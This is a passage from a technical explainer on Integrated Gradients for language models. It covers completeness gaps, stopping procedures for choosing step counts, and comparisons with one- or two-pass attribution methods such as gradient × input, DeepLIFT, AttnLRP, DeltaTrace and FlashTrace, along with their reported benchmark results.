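
The relative gap is the absolute gap divided by the change in the target, which can be close to zero even when individual tokens have large effects. Suppose one word contributes +3.00 to a log-probability and another contributes −2.95, for a total change of 0.05. An absolute gap of 0.02 is then a relative gap of 40%, although it is less than 1% of either word's score. More steps would reduce the percentage but may not improve the explanation in a way that matters to the user.

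One of Achara and colleagues' four synthetic questions had a change of only 0.00264. With IG and many points, the scores added up to 0.00265, a relative gap of 0.4%. A gap of 0.014, the median for matching prompts in the table above, would have been more than five times the change. For another question, where the change was 0.427, the same gap would have been about 3% of the change.

A small percentage gap can also mislead, because it may be large compared with the scores of individual tokens. If the summed log-probability of a long answer rises by 400 between the baseline and the prompt, a 1% gap is 4 units. With 1,000 prompt tokens, the average score is 0.4, so the gap equals the combined score of ten average tokens. Whether this matters depends on how the error is distributed across the tokens, which the gap does not show.

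It is safer to also compare the absolute gap with the scores the user wants to interpret. If two words' scores differ by 0.1, a gap of 4 gives reason to doubt their order, but a gap of 0.02 gives no obvious reason to. When the change in output is close to zero, dividing the gap by the sum of the absolute token scores gives a steadier percentage than dividing it by the change. In the example with +3.00 and −2.95, that percentage would be 0.3%.

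### Methods whose totals always match

Some methods force the scores to add up correctly, which makes the gap useless as a check. Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, proposed one for image classifiers. At each point on the path, their method takes the gradient $g$ and the target's change $d$ up to the next point. It then adds the following amount to the score of input $i$:

$$\frac{g_i^2}{\sum_j g_j^2}\; d$$

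The fractions add up to 1, so each step distributes exactly $d$. Adding these amounts over all steps gives $F(x) - F(x')$ for any number of steps, even one.

Yang and colleagues aimed to reduce noise in the scores. They argue that each step of ordinary IG includes some movement in directions that don't change the target, and that multiplying the gradient by this movement adds noise. They report better results on 11 image classifiers, all with 200 steps.

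In the two-token example, IDGI gives these scores:

| Steps | Score of $x$ | Score of $y$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.165 | 0.835 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 1 |
| Limit for many steps | 0.470 | 0.530 | 1 |

The total is correct from the start, but the score of $x$ nearly triples before it settles. The scores also converge to values other than the exact IG scores of 0.4 and 0.6, so IDGI is a different attribution method, not a faster way to compute IG. IDGI lacks linearity, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, so for a language model the scores for a summed target need not equal the sum of the scores for the separate answer tokens.

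The default estimator in *IG-Lens* has the same property. With four steps on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the layer scores for each answer token matched the change in its probability almost perfectly, because the estimator is designed to make them match. Rescaling ordinary IG scores to the correct total would also hide the gap. In all these cases, the user can still test convergence by comparing individual scores at different numbers of steps.

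### Convergence on image networks

In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) measured both the completeness gap and the stability of individual scores. Their method extends IG by dividing the change in the output among the routes a signal can take through the network. The shares of all the routes that start at one pixel add up to that pixel's IG score.

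On ViT-B/16, a transformer that classifies images, the relative gap for the "pill bottle" class was 1.8% with 128 steps, 0.9% with 256 and 0.2% with 512. Three other classes had very different gaps with the same 512 steps:

| Class | Relative gap with 512 steps |
|---|---|
| Mailbag | 0.05% |
| Tape player | 0.1% |
| Pill bottle | 0.2% |
| Convertible | 1.1% |

The largest gap is about 20 times the smallest, even though the model, the baseline and the number of steps are the same, so a step count that works for one input may be too low for another. These gaps are for class averages, where errors from different images can cancel, so single images may have larger gaps.

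A second experiment used a small network with three hidden layers, trained to recognize handwritten digits. Liu and colleagues examined 16,384 routes through one neuron on 1,012 images of the digit 3. The gap was below 1% of the output change with as few as 8 steps. But with 8 steps, every route through the neuron had a contribution of exactly zero on 179 images, which Liu and colleagues had to leave out of the ranking comparison. With 16 steps, the number of such images fell to 38. With 64 steps, the list of the strongest routes matched the list from 512 steps by more than 90% on the vast majority of images.

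The total thus converged well before the parts did. Each pixel's score is the sum of many route scores, so pixel scores may converge in fewer steps than route scores. Neither experiment involved a language model, so the step counts don't carry over to text.

### A stopping procedure

A sound check combines the gap with a comparison of the scores at two step counts:

1. Fix the target, the baseline, the attention mask and the numerical precision. Compute the target at both ends of the path.
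2. Compute the scores with $m$ steps, for example 32, and again with $2m$.
3. Compare the gap, the signed token scores and the top-ranked tokens.
4. If all three are within limits set in advance, stop and use the scores from $2m$ steps. Otherwise double $m$ again.
5. If the limits aren't met at the largest affordable $m$, report that the attribution did not converge, along with the final gap and the last change in the scores.

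*GNN-VIEW* also compares attributions at $m$ and $2m$ steps, using the correlation between them, and found that the gap still varied considerably with four steps. Achara and colleagues set more detailed limits for their IG calculations:

| Check | Limit |
|---|---|
| Mean absolute gap over the baselines | at most 0.01 |
| Largest absolute gap for any baseline | at most 0.05 |
| Cosine similarity between score vectors | at least 0.99 |
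| Relative difference between score vectors | at most 0.10 |
| Rank correlation between tokens | at least 0.95 |
| Overlap of the top three tokens | at least 0.80 |

The relative difference is the length of the difference between the two score vectors, divided by the length of one of them. Cosine similarity ignores overall scale, so it would miss an error that doubled every score. With three tokens, an overlap of at least 0.80 requires all three to match. Achara and colleagues describe the limits as working choices for their own study, not guarantees of quality. The first two limits apply to a target between 0 and 1 and would be far too strict for a summed log-probability that changes by hundreds.

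In the two-token example, the right sum gives the following results as $m$ doubles:

| Steps | Score of $x$ | Score of $y$ | Gap | Relative difference from previous row | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0 | – | $x$ |
| 8 | 0.550 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.30 | $x$ |
| 16 | 0.475 | 0.525 | 0 | 0.15 | $y$ |
| 32 | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0 | 0.07 | $y$ |

A user who checked only the gap and the top token would have stopped at eight steps with the wrong answer. The limit on the relative difference extends the calculation to 32 steps, where the order is right and the scores are within 0.04 of their exact values.

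The last change also gives a rough estimate of the remaining error. For a smooth curve, doubling $m$ halves the error of a one-sided sum, so the remaining error is about as large as that change. For the midpoint and trapezoid rules, it is about a third of that change.

Doubling is safer than adding one step at a time. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* repeated its analysis with one to seven steps. Its main result, a difference in how similar the attributions were, came out as follows:

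| Steps | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | −0.01 to 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.01 to 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.22 to 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.20 to 0.39 |
| 6 | 0.27 | 0.18 to 0.37 |
| 7 | 0.26 | 0.16 to 0.36 |

The results for two and three steps agree, but the value triples at four steps. After that, the changes are small compared with the intervals. Someone who compared only the results for two and three steps would have reported an effect less than half the final size.

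The procedure need not take much computation. With the trapezoid rule, a run that starts at 32 intervals and stops at 64 takes 65 gradients, because the second run reuses all the first run's points. Gauss–Legendre takes 96. For thousands of prompts, a user could run the full procedure on a varied sample, choose a step count that works for nearly all of it, and then check only the completeness gap on the rest. Any prompt with an unusually large gap would then go through the full procedure. The gap check would miss some prompts whose errors cancel, but it adds only about one step of computation per prompt.

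### More steps for a few baselines

If an analysis averages over many baselines, the number of steps can differ between them. Achara and colleagues did this for one synthetic question on a classifier built from SmolLM3-3B. They computed a separate IG integral for each of 128 baseline prompts, using 512 points for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five:

$$123 \times 512 + 5 \times 2{,}048 = 73{,}216$$

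They don't explain how they picked the five baselines, which were probably ones that still had large gaps with 512 points. The final gaps averaged 0.004, and the largest was 0.025, which met both of their limits.

They checked the gap for each baseline before averaging. Gaps of +0.2 and −0.2 would average to zero even though neither integral was accurate.

The uneven allocation took 73,216 gradients, 28% of the 262,144 needed to use 2,048 points for every baseline. Achara and colleagues didn't run the larger calculation, so nobody knows how much accuracy it would have added. The 73,216 total excludes earlier runs and repeated tests, and the paper did not measure any saving in time.

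Even with the reduced number, the calculation took roughly $1.8 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP by the formula $4N \cdot S \cdot m$, since the question had about 205 tokens of text. This is about as much as explaining all 200 answer tokens separately, with shared forward passes, in the earlier example with 8 billion parameters. Most of it comes from the number of baselines, since a single baseline with 512 points would take about $1.3 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP.

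Passing the numerical checks doesn't establish what the scores mean, because they also depend on the baseline. The question contained a test result that distinguished between two possible diagnoses. This test result received 2% of the total attribution magnitude when averaged over the 128 baseline prompts, but 53% when the only baseline was a matching prompt without the test result. Both calculations met the numerical criteria. The matching prompt had the same embeddings as the input at most positions, and IG always gives those positions a score of zero, so the total was divided among far fewer positions.

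### When more steps change nothing

Sometimes the gap stays large no matter how many steps the program takes. A Captum user described such a case with a text classifier based on DistilBERT, a small language model. The baseline contained only start, end and padding tokens. The user ran IG from the baseline to the text, then from the text to the baseline. With 300 steps, the gap was −0.001 in one direction and 0.387 in the other, and both were the same with 900 steps.

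Too few steps can't easily explain this. On a smooth curve, three times as many steps would cut the error of even a one-sided sum to about a third. The difference between the two directions is stronger evidence. Swapping the ends reverses the path, so the point at $\alpha$ becomes the point at $1 - \alpha$. Captum's default, Gauss–Legendre quadrature, places its points and weights symmetrically, as do the midpoint and trapezoid rules. Both runs therefore evaluate the gradient at the same points with the same weights, and only the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ changes sign. Every score should change sign, and so should the gap:

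$$\delta_{\text{swapped}} = -\,\delta$$

Apart from rounding, two runs that integrate the same function with a symmetric rule cannot produce gaps of −0.001 and 0.387. If the user kept the default rule, the runs must have differed in something other than direction.

The attention mask, which marks the padding tokens that the model should ignore, is a plausible cause, though the report alone doesn't prove it. The user supplied one mask with the text and another with the baseline. The program may interpolate between the embeddings but apply the text's mask along the whole path. If it then computes the baseline output with the baseline's own mask, the attributions and the output change they should add up to come from different functions. More steps would bring the sum of the attributions closer to its own integral, but the gap would settle at the difference between the model's baseline outputs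 under the two masks.

A user can test for a set-up problem with two forward passes. The first runs the baseline text normally, with its own mask. The second feeds the baseline's embeddings into the model with the exact settings used for the path, at $\alpha = 0$. If the results differ, the problem lies in the set-up.

Achara and colleagues recommend this comparison and found large differences. They had to fit their matching prompts to the length and mask of the original question, which shifted the change in the target by 0.20 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1. For one question, adding the test result lowered the model's uncertainty by 0.479 when the model processed both prompts normally, but raised it by 0.003 after the fitting. The IG scores added up to that increase with a gap of 0.00001, so they passed the usual completeness check, but they no longer explained the drop that the user would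 want to understand.

Other faults can leave a gap that doesn't shrink. If dropout is still active, the function changes randomly from one pass to the next. In 16-bit arithmetic, rounding can keep the gap from falling below a certain level, and Achara and colleagues found that one calculation on Llama-2-7B produced non-finite values in float16 but not in bfloat16. Repeating a single prompt in 32-bit precision shows whether rounding is the cause. If the gap persists in 32-bit precision and both ends of the path give the expected values, the target may have a jump too narrow for the steps to capture. The values from the forward passes show which interval contains the jump, and the user can add points there instead of doubling the number along the whole path.

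## Approximations that need only one or two passes

IG with 50 steps takes 50 forward and 50 backward passes, plus more to check convergence. Several methods need only one or two of each. Some evaluate IG's formula at very few points. Others change the backward pass or don't use gradients, so their scores can differ from IG's even when computed exactly.

### Gradient × input as a first-order approximation

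Gradient × input uses a single gradient, at the real input. Write $\Delta_i = x_i - x'_i$ for the change in input $i$ from the baseline. A Taylor expansion from the real input back to the baseline gives

$$F(x') = F(x) - \sum_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\,\Delta_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} H_{ij}\,\Delta_i \Delta_j - \dots$$

All the derivatives are those at the real input, and $H_{ij}$ is the second derivative with respect to $x_i$ and $x_j$. Gradient × input keeps only the first-order terms, so its scores add up to

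$$\sum_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\,\Delta_i = F(x) - F(x') + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} H_{ij}\,\Delta_i \Delta_j - \dots$$

Expanding the gradient inside IG's integral in the same way gives the leading error of each score:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\,\Delta_i - \mathrm{IG}_i \approx \frac{1}{2}\,\Delta_i \sum_j H_{ij}\,\Delta_j$$

For $F = xy$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(2,3)$, the only nonzero second derivative is the mixed one, which equals 1. The error for each input is $\frac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 3 = 3$, so both scores were 6 instead of 3. The formula is exact here because the third derivatives of $xy$ are all zero.

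Gradient × input is also the right Riemann sum for IG with one interval, so a user who finds it too inaccurate can add steps to get IG. In the example with 8 billion parameters and 1,200 tokens, gradient × input takes $3.8 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP, twice the compute needed to generate the answer with a cache.

The two methods agree exactly when the gradient is the same along the whole path. This holds for linear functions and some nonlinear ones. Suppose the baseline is zero and scaling the input by $\alpha$ scales the output by $\alpha^k$. The gradient at $\alpha x$ is then $\alpha^{k-1}$ times the gradient at $x$, and averaging this factor over the path gives $1/k$, so gradient × input is $k$ times IG. A ReLU network without bias terms has $k = 1$, so the scores are equal. For $xy$, $k = 2$, so gradient × input doubles every IG score but leaves the ranking unchanged. Transformers don't scale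 this way because of their normalization layers and softmax, so the size of their error has to be measured.

### Saturation

If the function is flat at the real input, gradient × input can miss the entire change in output. Sundararajan and colleagues' ReLU example, which is equivalent to $F = \min(x, 1)$, shows this. With baseline 0 and input 2, gradient × input gives 0, while IG gives $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, the true change. The second-order term doesn't reveal the error, because $F$ stops rising at $x = 1$ and all its derivatives at $x = 2$ are zero.

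A language model's log-probability also flattens once the model is nearly certain. In the earlier example with two candidate tokens, the log-probability rose by 4.018 as the difference between their logits rose from −4 to 16. But its slope at the real input is 0.000002, so gradient × input would give every token a score close to zero. The logit difference does not flatten in this way, so logits suit gradient × input better than log-probabilities do, although functions inside the network can still saturate.

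Moving the single gradient to the middle of the path takes no more computation and removes the second-order error. It doesn't solve saturation, as this table of computed totals shows:

| Where the program takes gradients | $xy$ | $\min(x,1)$ | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real input | 12 | 0 | 0.000002 |
| Midpoint of the path | 6 | 0 or 2 | 0.049 |
| Two midpoints | 6 | 1 | 2.690 |
| Two Gauss–Legendre points | 6 | 1 | 4.436 |
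| True change | 6 | 1 | 4.018 |

For $\min(x,1)$, the midpoint of the path from 0 to 2 is at the corner, $x = 1$, so the one-point result depends on which slope the software uses there. Two midpoints give the correct value of 1, but only because the corner is halfway along the path. With an input of 3 instead of 2, they would give 1.5, although the correct value is still 1.

Two Gauss–Legendre points come within about 10% on the log-probability, which is good for two forward and two backward passes, but they could easily miss a steeper rise between them. Unlike gradient × input, the midpoint method takes the gradient at an artificial mixture of the prompt and the baseline, and a single odd gradient there would determine all the scores.

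### DeepLIFT's finite differences

Another way around saturation is to compare the two ends of the path directly. DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje published in 2017, runs the network on the input and on a reference, which plays the same role as IG's baseline. It then works backward through the network, and at each nonlinear function it replaces the derivative with the ratio of the two observed changes:

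$$\text{slope} = \frac{\text{output at the input} - \text{output at the reference}}{\text{input value} - \text{reference value}}$$

For $\min(x,1)$, this slope is $(1-0)/(2-0) = 0.5$, and multiplying it by the change of 2 in $x$ gives a score of 1, the same as IG. The calculation takes two forward passes and one modified backward pass. This is about $6N \cdot S$ FLOP, the same as one and a half IG steps.

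DeepLIFT's original rules covered linear layers and nonlinear functions of one variable. Attention multiplies attention weights by value vectors, and both change between the two runs. Applying DeepLIFT to a transformer therefore also requires a rule for dividing the change in a product between its factors.

### AttnLRP's relevance rules

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs no reference run. It starts with the value of the target, called relevance, and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn until it reaches the embeddings. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes the guiding principle as conservation: in every layer, the neurons' contributions add up to the logit. For a linear layer with $z_j = \sum_i W_{ji}x_i$, the basic rule is

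$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{W_{ji}\,x_i}{z_j + \varepsilon}\,R_j$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. If two inputs contribute 4 and −1 to an output of 3 whose relevance is also 3, they receive relevances of 4 and −1. An activation function with one input passes its relevance back unchanged. For $\min(x,1)$ at $x = 2$, LRP therefore gives $x$ a score of 1, even though the gradient there is zero.

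The first versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) for transformers left out the feed-forward blocks. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) derives rules for the whole network, including three operations that the standard LRP rules handle badly.

In the matrix product in attention, the relevance of each product is split equally between its two factors. Suppose a token attends to two earlier tokens with attention scores 1.10 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If their values are 4 and 2, the output is $3 + 0.5 = 3.5$. If the output's relevance is also 3.5, the first weight and the first value each receive 1.5, and the second weight and value each receive 0.25.

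The relevance of the weights then has to pass back through the softmax. With attention scores $x_i$ and weights $s_i$, the rule is

$$R_i^{\text{score}} = x_i\Big(R_i^{\text{weight}} - s_i \sum_j R_j^{\text{weight}}\Big)$$

The first score receives $1.10 \times (1.5 - 0.75 \times 1.75) \approx 0.21$ and the second receives 0. The weights had a total relevance of 1.75, so about 1.54 does not reach the scores. Achtibat and colleagues assign this remainder to a bias term, because a softmax has a nonzero output even when all its inputs are zero. They regard the relevance as preserved, but the token scores no longer add up to the target.

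The result also depends on how the program implements the softmax. Programs often subtract the largest score from every score to prevent overflow, which doesn't change the weights. The same rule would give 0 to the first score and 0.21 to the second if it were applied to the shifted scores, 0 and −1.10.

A rule based on the products of the gradient and the input would lose almost all the relevance at a normalization layer. RMSNorm, the usual kind in recent models, divides a vector by its root mean square, so doubling the vector leaves the output almost unchanged, and the products sum to nearly zero. Achtibat and colleagues avoid this by treating the divisor as a constant and passing the relevance through unchanged.

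*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes such a calculation as the input multiplied by a modified gradient:

$$R(x) = x \odot \widetilde{\nabla}_x F$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. AttnLRP computes all the scores in one forward and one backward pass, with a little extra work at each operation, so it takes roughly as much computation as gradient × input. Achtibat and colleagues report that AttnLRP was more faithful than the alternatives on Llama 2, Mixtral 8x7B and Flan-T5. They found gradient × input noisy and report that IG did not fix this in large transformers.

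Modified rules tie LRP to the model's architecture because an LRP program needs a rule for every kind of operation, whereas IG works with any differentiable model. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) reduces this burden by applying rules to the record of elementary operations that the software already keeps for the backward pass. The same program can then handle many architectures, provided it has a rule for each operation in the record.

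### DeltaTrace: secant slopes between two runs

Liang and colleagues return to finite differences with DeltaTrace and extend them to every operation in a transformer. The user chooses which prompt tokens to explain. The reference prompt has the end-of-sequence marker in place of each of those tokens, while the other tokens and the response stay the same. The method then has four stages:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and the response, and compute the target.
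2. Run it on the reference prompt and the same response.
3. Go backward from the target once, using secant slopes in place of derivatives.
4. Multiply the slope at each embedding entry by that entry's change, and add up the results for each token.

DeepLIFT's rule uses a secant slope, which is the slope of the straight line between two points on a curve. In the log-probability example, the secant slope is $4.018/20 \approx 0.2$, while the derivative with respect to the logit difference at the real input is about 0.0000001. Saturation at the real input therefore doesn't remove the contribution.

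Products need more care. Suppose an attention weight $P$ rises from 0.2 in the reference run to 0.6 in the original run, and the value $V$ that it multiplies rises from 1 to 4. Their product rises from 0.2 to 2.4, a change of 2.2, which has three parts:

$$\underbrace{0.2 \times 3}_{\text{value alone}} + \underbrace{0.4 \times 1}_{\text{weight alone}} + \underbrace{0.4 \times 3}_{\text{interaction}} = 0.6 + 0.4 + 1.2$$

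The interaction exists only because both factors changed. DeltaTrace divides it equally, so the value receives $0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2$ and the weight receives $0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0$. Multiplying each change by the other factor's average gives the same numbers, $3 \times 0.4 = 1.2$ and $0.4 \times 2.5 = 1.0$. Multiplying each change by the ordinary derivative at the original run would give 1.8 and 1.6. Their sum of 3.4 is too high by 1.2 because it counts the interaction twice.

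The softmax and normalization have their own formulas, which also reproduce the observed change exactly. Unlike AttnLRP, DeltaTrace includes the change in the normalization's divisor. If every operation divides its output change among its inputs without a remainder, the total stays the same all the way back to the embeddings:

$$\sum_i A_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

Here $A_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $x'$ is the reference prompt. As with IDGI, the scores add up to the required total by construction, so any completeness gap must come from rounding or a programming error.

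For a single product whose factors change in a straight line, splitting the interaction equally gives the same result as IG. In a deeper calculation the two can differ. Consider $F = x^2y$, with both inputs going from 0 to 1:

| Calculation | Score of $x$ | Score of $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Finite differences, program computes $(x \cdot x) \cdot y$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Finite differences, program computes $x \cdot (x \cdot y)$ | 0.75 | 0.25 |

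If the program computes $x \cdot x$ first, the last multiplication splits the change equally between that square and $y$, so $x$ and $y$ each score 1/2. If it computes $x \cdot y$ first, half the change goes directly to $x$ and the other half is split equally between $x$ and $y$, so $x$ scores 3/4 and $y$ scores 1/4. The scores differ even though both programs compute the same function and both totals equal 1. AttnLRP also splits products equally and gives the same two answers. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection to DeepLIFT and LRP in 2017. They pointed out that finite differences do not obey the chain rule. Derivatives do, so IG gives the same scores for any two networks that compute the same function.

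This matters more when someone compares two architectures than when everyone runs the same model with the same software, because a difference in scores between architectures could come from how each one arranges its multiplications.

### DeltaTrace's results on Qwen3-8B

Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on 1,243 examples with Qwen3-8B. Ten synthetic tasks, with 100 examples each, required the model to find inserted facts or follow a chain of variable assignments. The other 243 examples came from HotpotQA and MoreHopQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and from the mathematics benchmark MATH.

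The main test masked prompt tokens in 20 steps, starting with the highest scores, and recomputed the log-probability of the full response after each step. RISE is the area under the resulting curve on a scale from 0 to 1. It is low when the highest-scoring tokens are the ones the response depends on. The table gives RISE for some of the tasks, alongside AttnLRP and FlashTrace, a method for long responses:

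| Task | AttnLRP | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the values of 2 keys | 0.196 | 0.068 | 0.072 |
| Find the values of 8 keys | 0.377 | 0.352 | 0.429 |
| Find 8 values of one key | 0.285 | 0.183 | 0.116 |
| Follow a variable over 10 hops | 0.357 | 0.143 | 0.140 |
| HotpotQA | 0.155 | 0.033 | 0.028 |
| MATH | 0.368 | 0.349 | 0.232 |
| MoreHopQA | 0.286 | 0.128 | 0.070 |

DeltaTrace had the lowest RISE on 10 of the 13 tasks, but it was worse than FlashTrace on all three tasks that required several keys. It was best on 11 tasks on MAS, a related measure that also penalizes scores whose size doesn't match the drop in the response's log-probability.

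The test somewhat favours DeltaTrace because it masks tokens with the same end-of-sequence marker that defines the reference prompt. Another test avoids this by counting how much of the annotated evidence appears among the highest-scoring tokens. In the six tasks with inserted facts, DeltaTrace found 6 to 24 percentage points more of the evidence than FlashTrace. On HotpotQA, DeltaTrace found all the supporting facts in 85.4% of examples, compared with 87.5% for AttnLRP, a difference of one example out of 48.

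Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with six other methods, but IG wasn't one of them. Their results therefore can't show whether secant slopes give better or worse explanations than IG, or how closely the two agree on a real language model.

On 16 of the examples, DeltaTrace took 11.40 seconds in total and FlashTrace took 12.16, or roughly 0.7 and 0.8 seconds per example. Peak memory was 18.76 GB for DeltaTrace and 21.49 GB for FlashTrace, including about 16 GB of weights. DeltaTrace keeps memory low by recomputing the activations one layer at a time during the reverse pass.

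Two forward passes take $4N$ FLOP per token, recomputing both adds another $4N$, and the reverse pass takes about $2N$. The total is about $10N$, or two and a half IG steps, so DeltaTrace should need about a twentieth of the arithmetic of IG with 50 steps. This estimate leaves out attention, where DeltaTrace has to go over the text more than once.

Liang and colleagues also applied DeltaTrace to Qwen3.5-9B, which replaces some of its attention layers with a recurrent memory. They had to derive a separate rule for that memory. They compared the results only with FlashTrace, and DeltaTrace had a lower RISE on 9 of the 13 tasks and a lower MAS on 12.

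### FlashTrace: many output tokens at once

*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces FlashTrace, which is designed for responses with thousands of reasoning tokens. In every layer, FlashTrace measures how much of each token's vector comes from each earlier token, and it adds up these shares over the layers. It uses no gradients.

To score a contribution $z$ to a vector $y$, FlashTrace computes how much shorter $y$ would be without it:

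$$\text{score} = \max\big(0,\; \|y\|_1 - \|y - z\|_1\big)$$

The length $\|y\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries. If $y = (3, 1)$ and $z = (2, 0)$, removing $z$ reduces the length from 4 to 2, so the score is 2. If $z = (-2, 0)$, removing it increases the length to 6, and the score is 0. FlashTrace therefore can't distinguish a word that opposes the response from one that has no effect.

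Earlier methods of this kind scored one output token at a time. In attention, source token $j$ contributes $\alpha_{ij}v_j$ to output token $i$, where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight. The vector $v_j$ is the same for every output token, so the program can add up the weights first:

$$\sum_i \alpha_{ij}\,v_j = v_j \sum_i \alpha_{ij}$$

If three output tokens attend to a source token with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, their combined contribution is $0.6\,v_j$. The program then computes one score, against the sum of the three output vectors, instead of three. For $M$ output tokens and vectors of width $d$, the work per source token falls from about $M \cdot d$ to $M + d$. With 200 output tokens and a width of 4,096, that reduces the work by a factor of about 190.

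Positive and negative contributions to different output tokens can cancel in this sum, as they can in IG with a summed target. Pan and colleagues mention this but didn't find that it harmed their results.

FlashTrace is also designed to trace the answer back through the model's reasoning. Most of the answer's score usually goes to the reasoning just before it, not to the prompt. FlashTrace therefore runs a second calculation, called a hop, that explains the reasoning tokens, weighted by their scores from the first. If the first calculation gives 10% to the prompt and 90% to the reasoning, and the second traces 30% of the reasoning to the prompt, the prompt's total share is $0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.30 = 0.37$.

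The evidence that this second calculation helps is weak. The pilot study that motivated it used a single example. On MoreHopQA, RISE was 0.127 without the second calculation and 0.128 with it, while MAS improved from 0.209 to 0.205. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that following a limited number of hops misses influence spread over many weak paths. In one of its examples, a police officer's cap ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct attribution, 51st by the strongest path, and 2nd by the sum of all paths.

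Pan and colleagues describe two further weaknesses. When many tokens each provide a little evidence, the scores spread thinly and the important tokens may not rank near the top. Formatting and connecting words can also receive scores that are too high. In such cases, they advise treating the scores as a rough guide to where the evidence is.

### How much faster FlashTrace is

The headline figure is a speedup of more than 130 times over Information Flow Routes (IFR), the method on which FlashTrace builds. This was for a prompt of 100 tokens and a response of 5,000, on a machine with five Nvidia A800 GPUs. FlashTrace took under 20 seconds, while IFR took over 38 minutes because it explained each response token separately. The advantage is much smaller in the paper's other comparisons:

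| Task | IFR | AttnLRP | FlashTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response of 5,000 tokens | over 38 minutes | – | under 20 s |
| MoreHopQA, every reasoning token traced separately with IFR | 11.2 s | – | 0.72 s |
| HotpotQA, context of 2,048 tokens | 5.10 s | 1.19 s | 3.58 s |
| HotpotQA, context of 4,096 tokens | 12.71 s | 2.63 s | 9.12 s |

On HotpotQA, FlashTrace was only about 1.4 times as fast as IFR, and AttnLRP took about a third of FlashTrace's time. FlashTrace saves less time on short answers because there are fewer output tokens to combine.

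FlashTrace also needs every layer's attention matrices. Storing them for Qwen3-4B and 2,048 tokens brought peak memory to 35.4 GiB. Recomputing each layer's matrix when needed reduced this to 13.4 GiB but increased the time from 1.98 to 2.81 seconds.

Pan and colleagues also state that IG can take over 10 hours for a response of 5,000 tokens. The FLOP formula gives $2.1 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP for explaining each token separately with 50 steps and an 8-billion-parameter model. That would take almost six hours at the peak speed assumed earlier, so their figure is plausible. But IG can also merge the tokens into one target, their summed log-probability, which would take $8.2 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP, or about 8 seconds at the same speed. Most of the difference in time thus comes from merging the tokens, not from replacing IG. Pan and colleagues have no accuracy scores for IG because it ran out of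 memory on most of the test examples.

### Why the rankings of these methods disagree

Pan and colleagues found FlashTrace far better than AttnLRP and IFR at recovering the evidence in variable-tracking tasks. Liang and colleagues repeated two of these tasks with the same model and the same limit, the top 10% of tokens, and got very different results. The table gives the percentage of evidence tokens recovered:

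| Task | Method | Pan and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hops, 3 chains | IFR | 13.6 | 81.2 |
| | AttnLRP | 21.2 | 83.4 |
| | FlashTrace | 69.8 | 72.4 |
| 4 hops, 1 chain | IFR | 25.3 | 70.1 |
| | AttnLRP | 22.9 | 70.5 |
| | FlashTrace | 75.5 | 68.3 |

The most likely reason is that Liang and colleagues ranked only the tokens in the passage, while Pan and colleagues ranked all the input tokens. If AttnLRP and IFR give high scores to the question or the instructions, those tokens push the evidence out of the top 10%. Whether that is a fault depends on what the user wants to know, since the question does affect the answer.

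Yuan and colleagues found that AttnLRP and FlashTrace performed similarly on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images and text. On the MMStar benchmark, AttnLRP had a RISE of 0.384 and FlashTrace 0.394 (lower is better) when the test masked only image tokens. When it masked both images and text, FlashTrace was slightly better, with 0.204 against 0.219. None of the three papers tested DeepLIFT.

### What each method keeps from IG

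| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | What the scores add up to | Negative scores | Needs rules for each operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG with two steps | 2 | 2 | Roughly the change in the target | Yes | No |
| Gradient × input | 1 | 1 | First-order estimate of the change | Yes | No |
| DeepLIFT | 2 | 1, modified | The change in the target | Yes | Yes |
| AttnLRP | 1 | 1, modified | The target's value, minus what bias terms absorb | Yes | Yes |
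| DeltaTrace | 2, plus recomputation | 1, modified | The change in the target | Yes | Yes |
| FlashTrace | 1, plus scoring | 0 | A total fixed by normalization | No | Yes |

Only the methods in the first two rows approximate IG's path integral, and adding steps brings their scores closer to it. The other methods define scores differently, so their results may differ from IG's even with exact arithmetic. DeepLIFT and DeltaTrace depend on the choice of reference, as IG does. AttnLRP and FlashTrace use no reference, so their scores don't measure how the output would change if particular words were absent.

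A user who wants IG scores for thousands of prompts can measure how much gradient × input disagrees with IG by running IG to convergence on a small sample. For 1,000 prompts of similar length, running IG with 50 steps on 20 of them takes 1,000 gradients, the same number as running gradient × input on all of them.

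## How Captum and Inseq run the computation

Captum and Inseq both provide IG, so users rarely have to program it themselves. The libraries' defaults determine how many passes run, how many share a batch, and whether the user sees the completeness gap.

### One call to IntegratedGradients

The basic class in Captum is `IntegratedGradients`. A call with one input goes through these steps:

1. Look up the points $\alpha_k$ and weights $w_k$ of the chosen quadrature rule.
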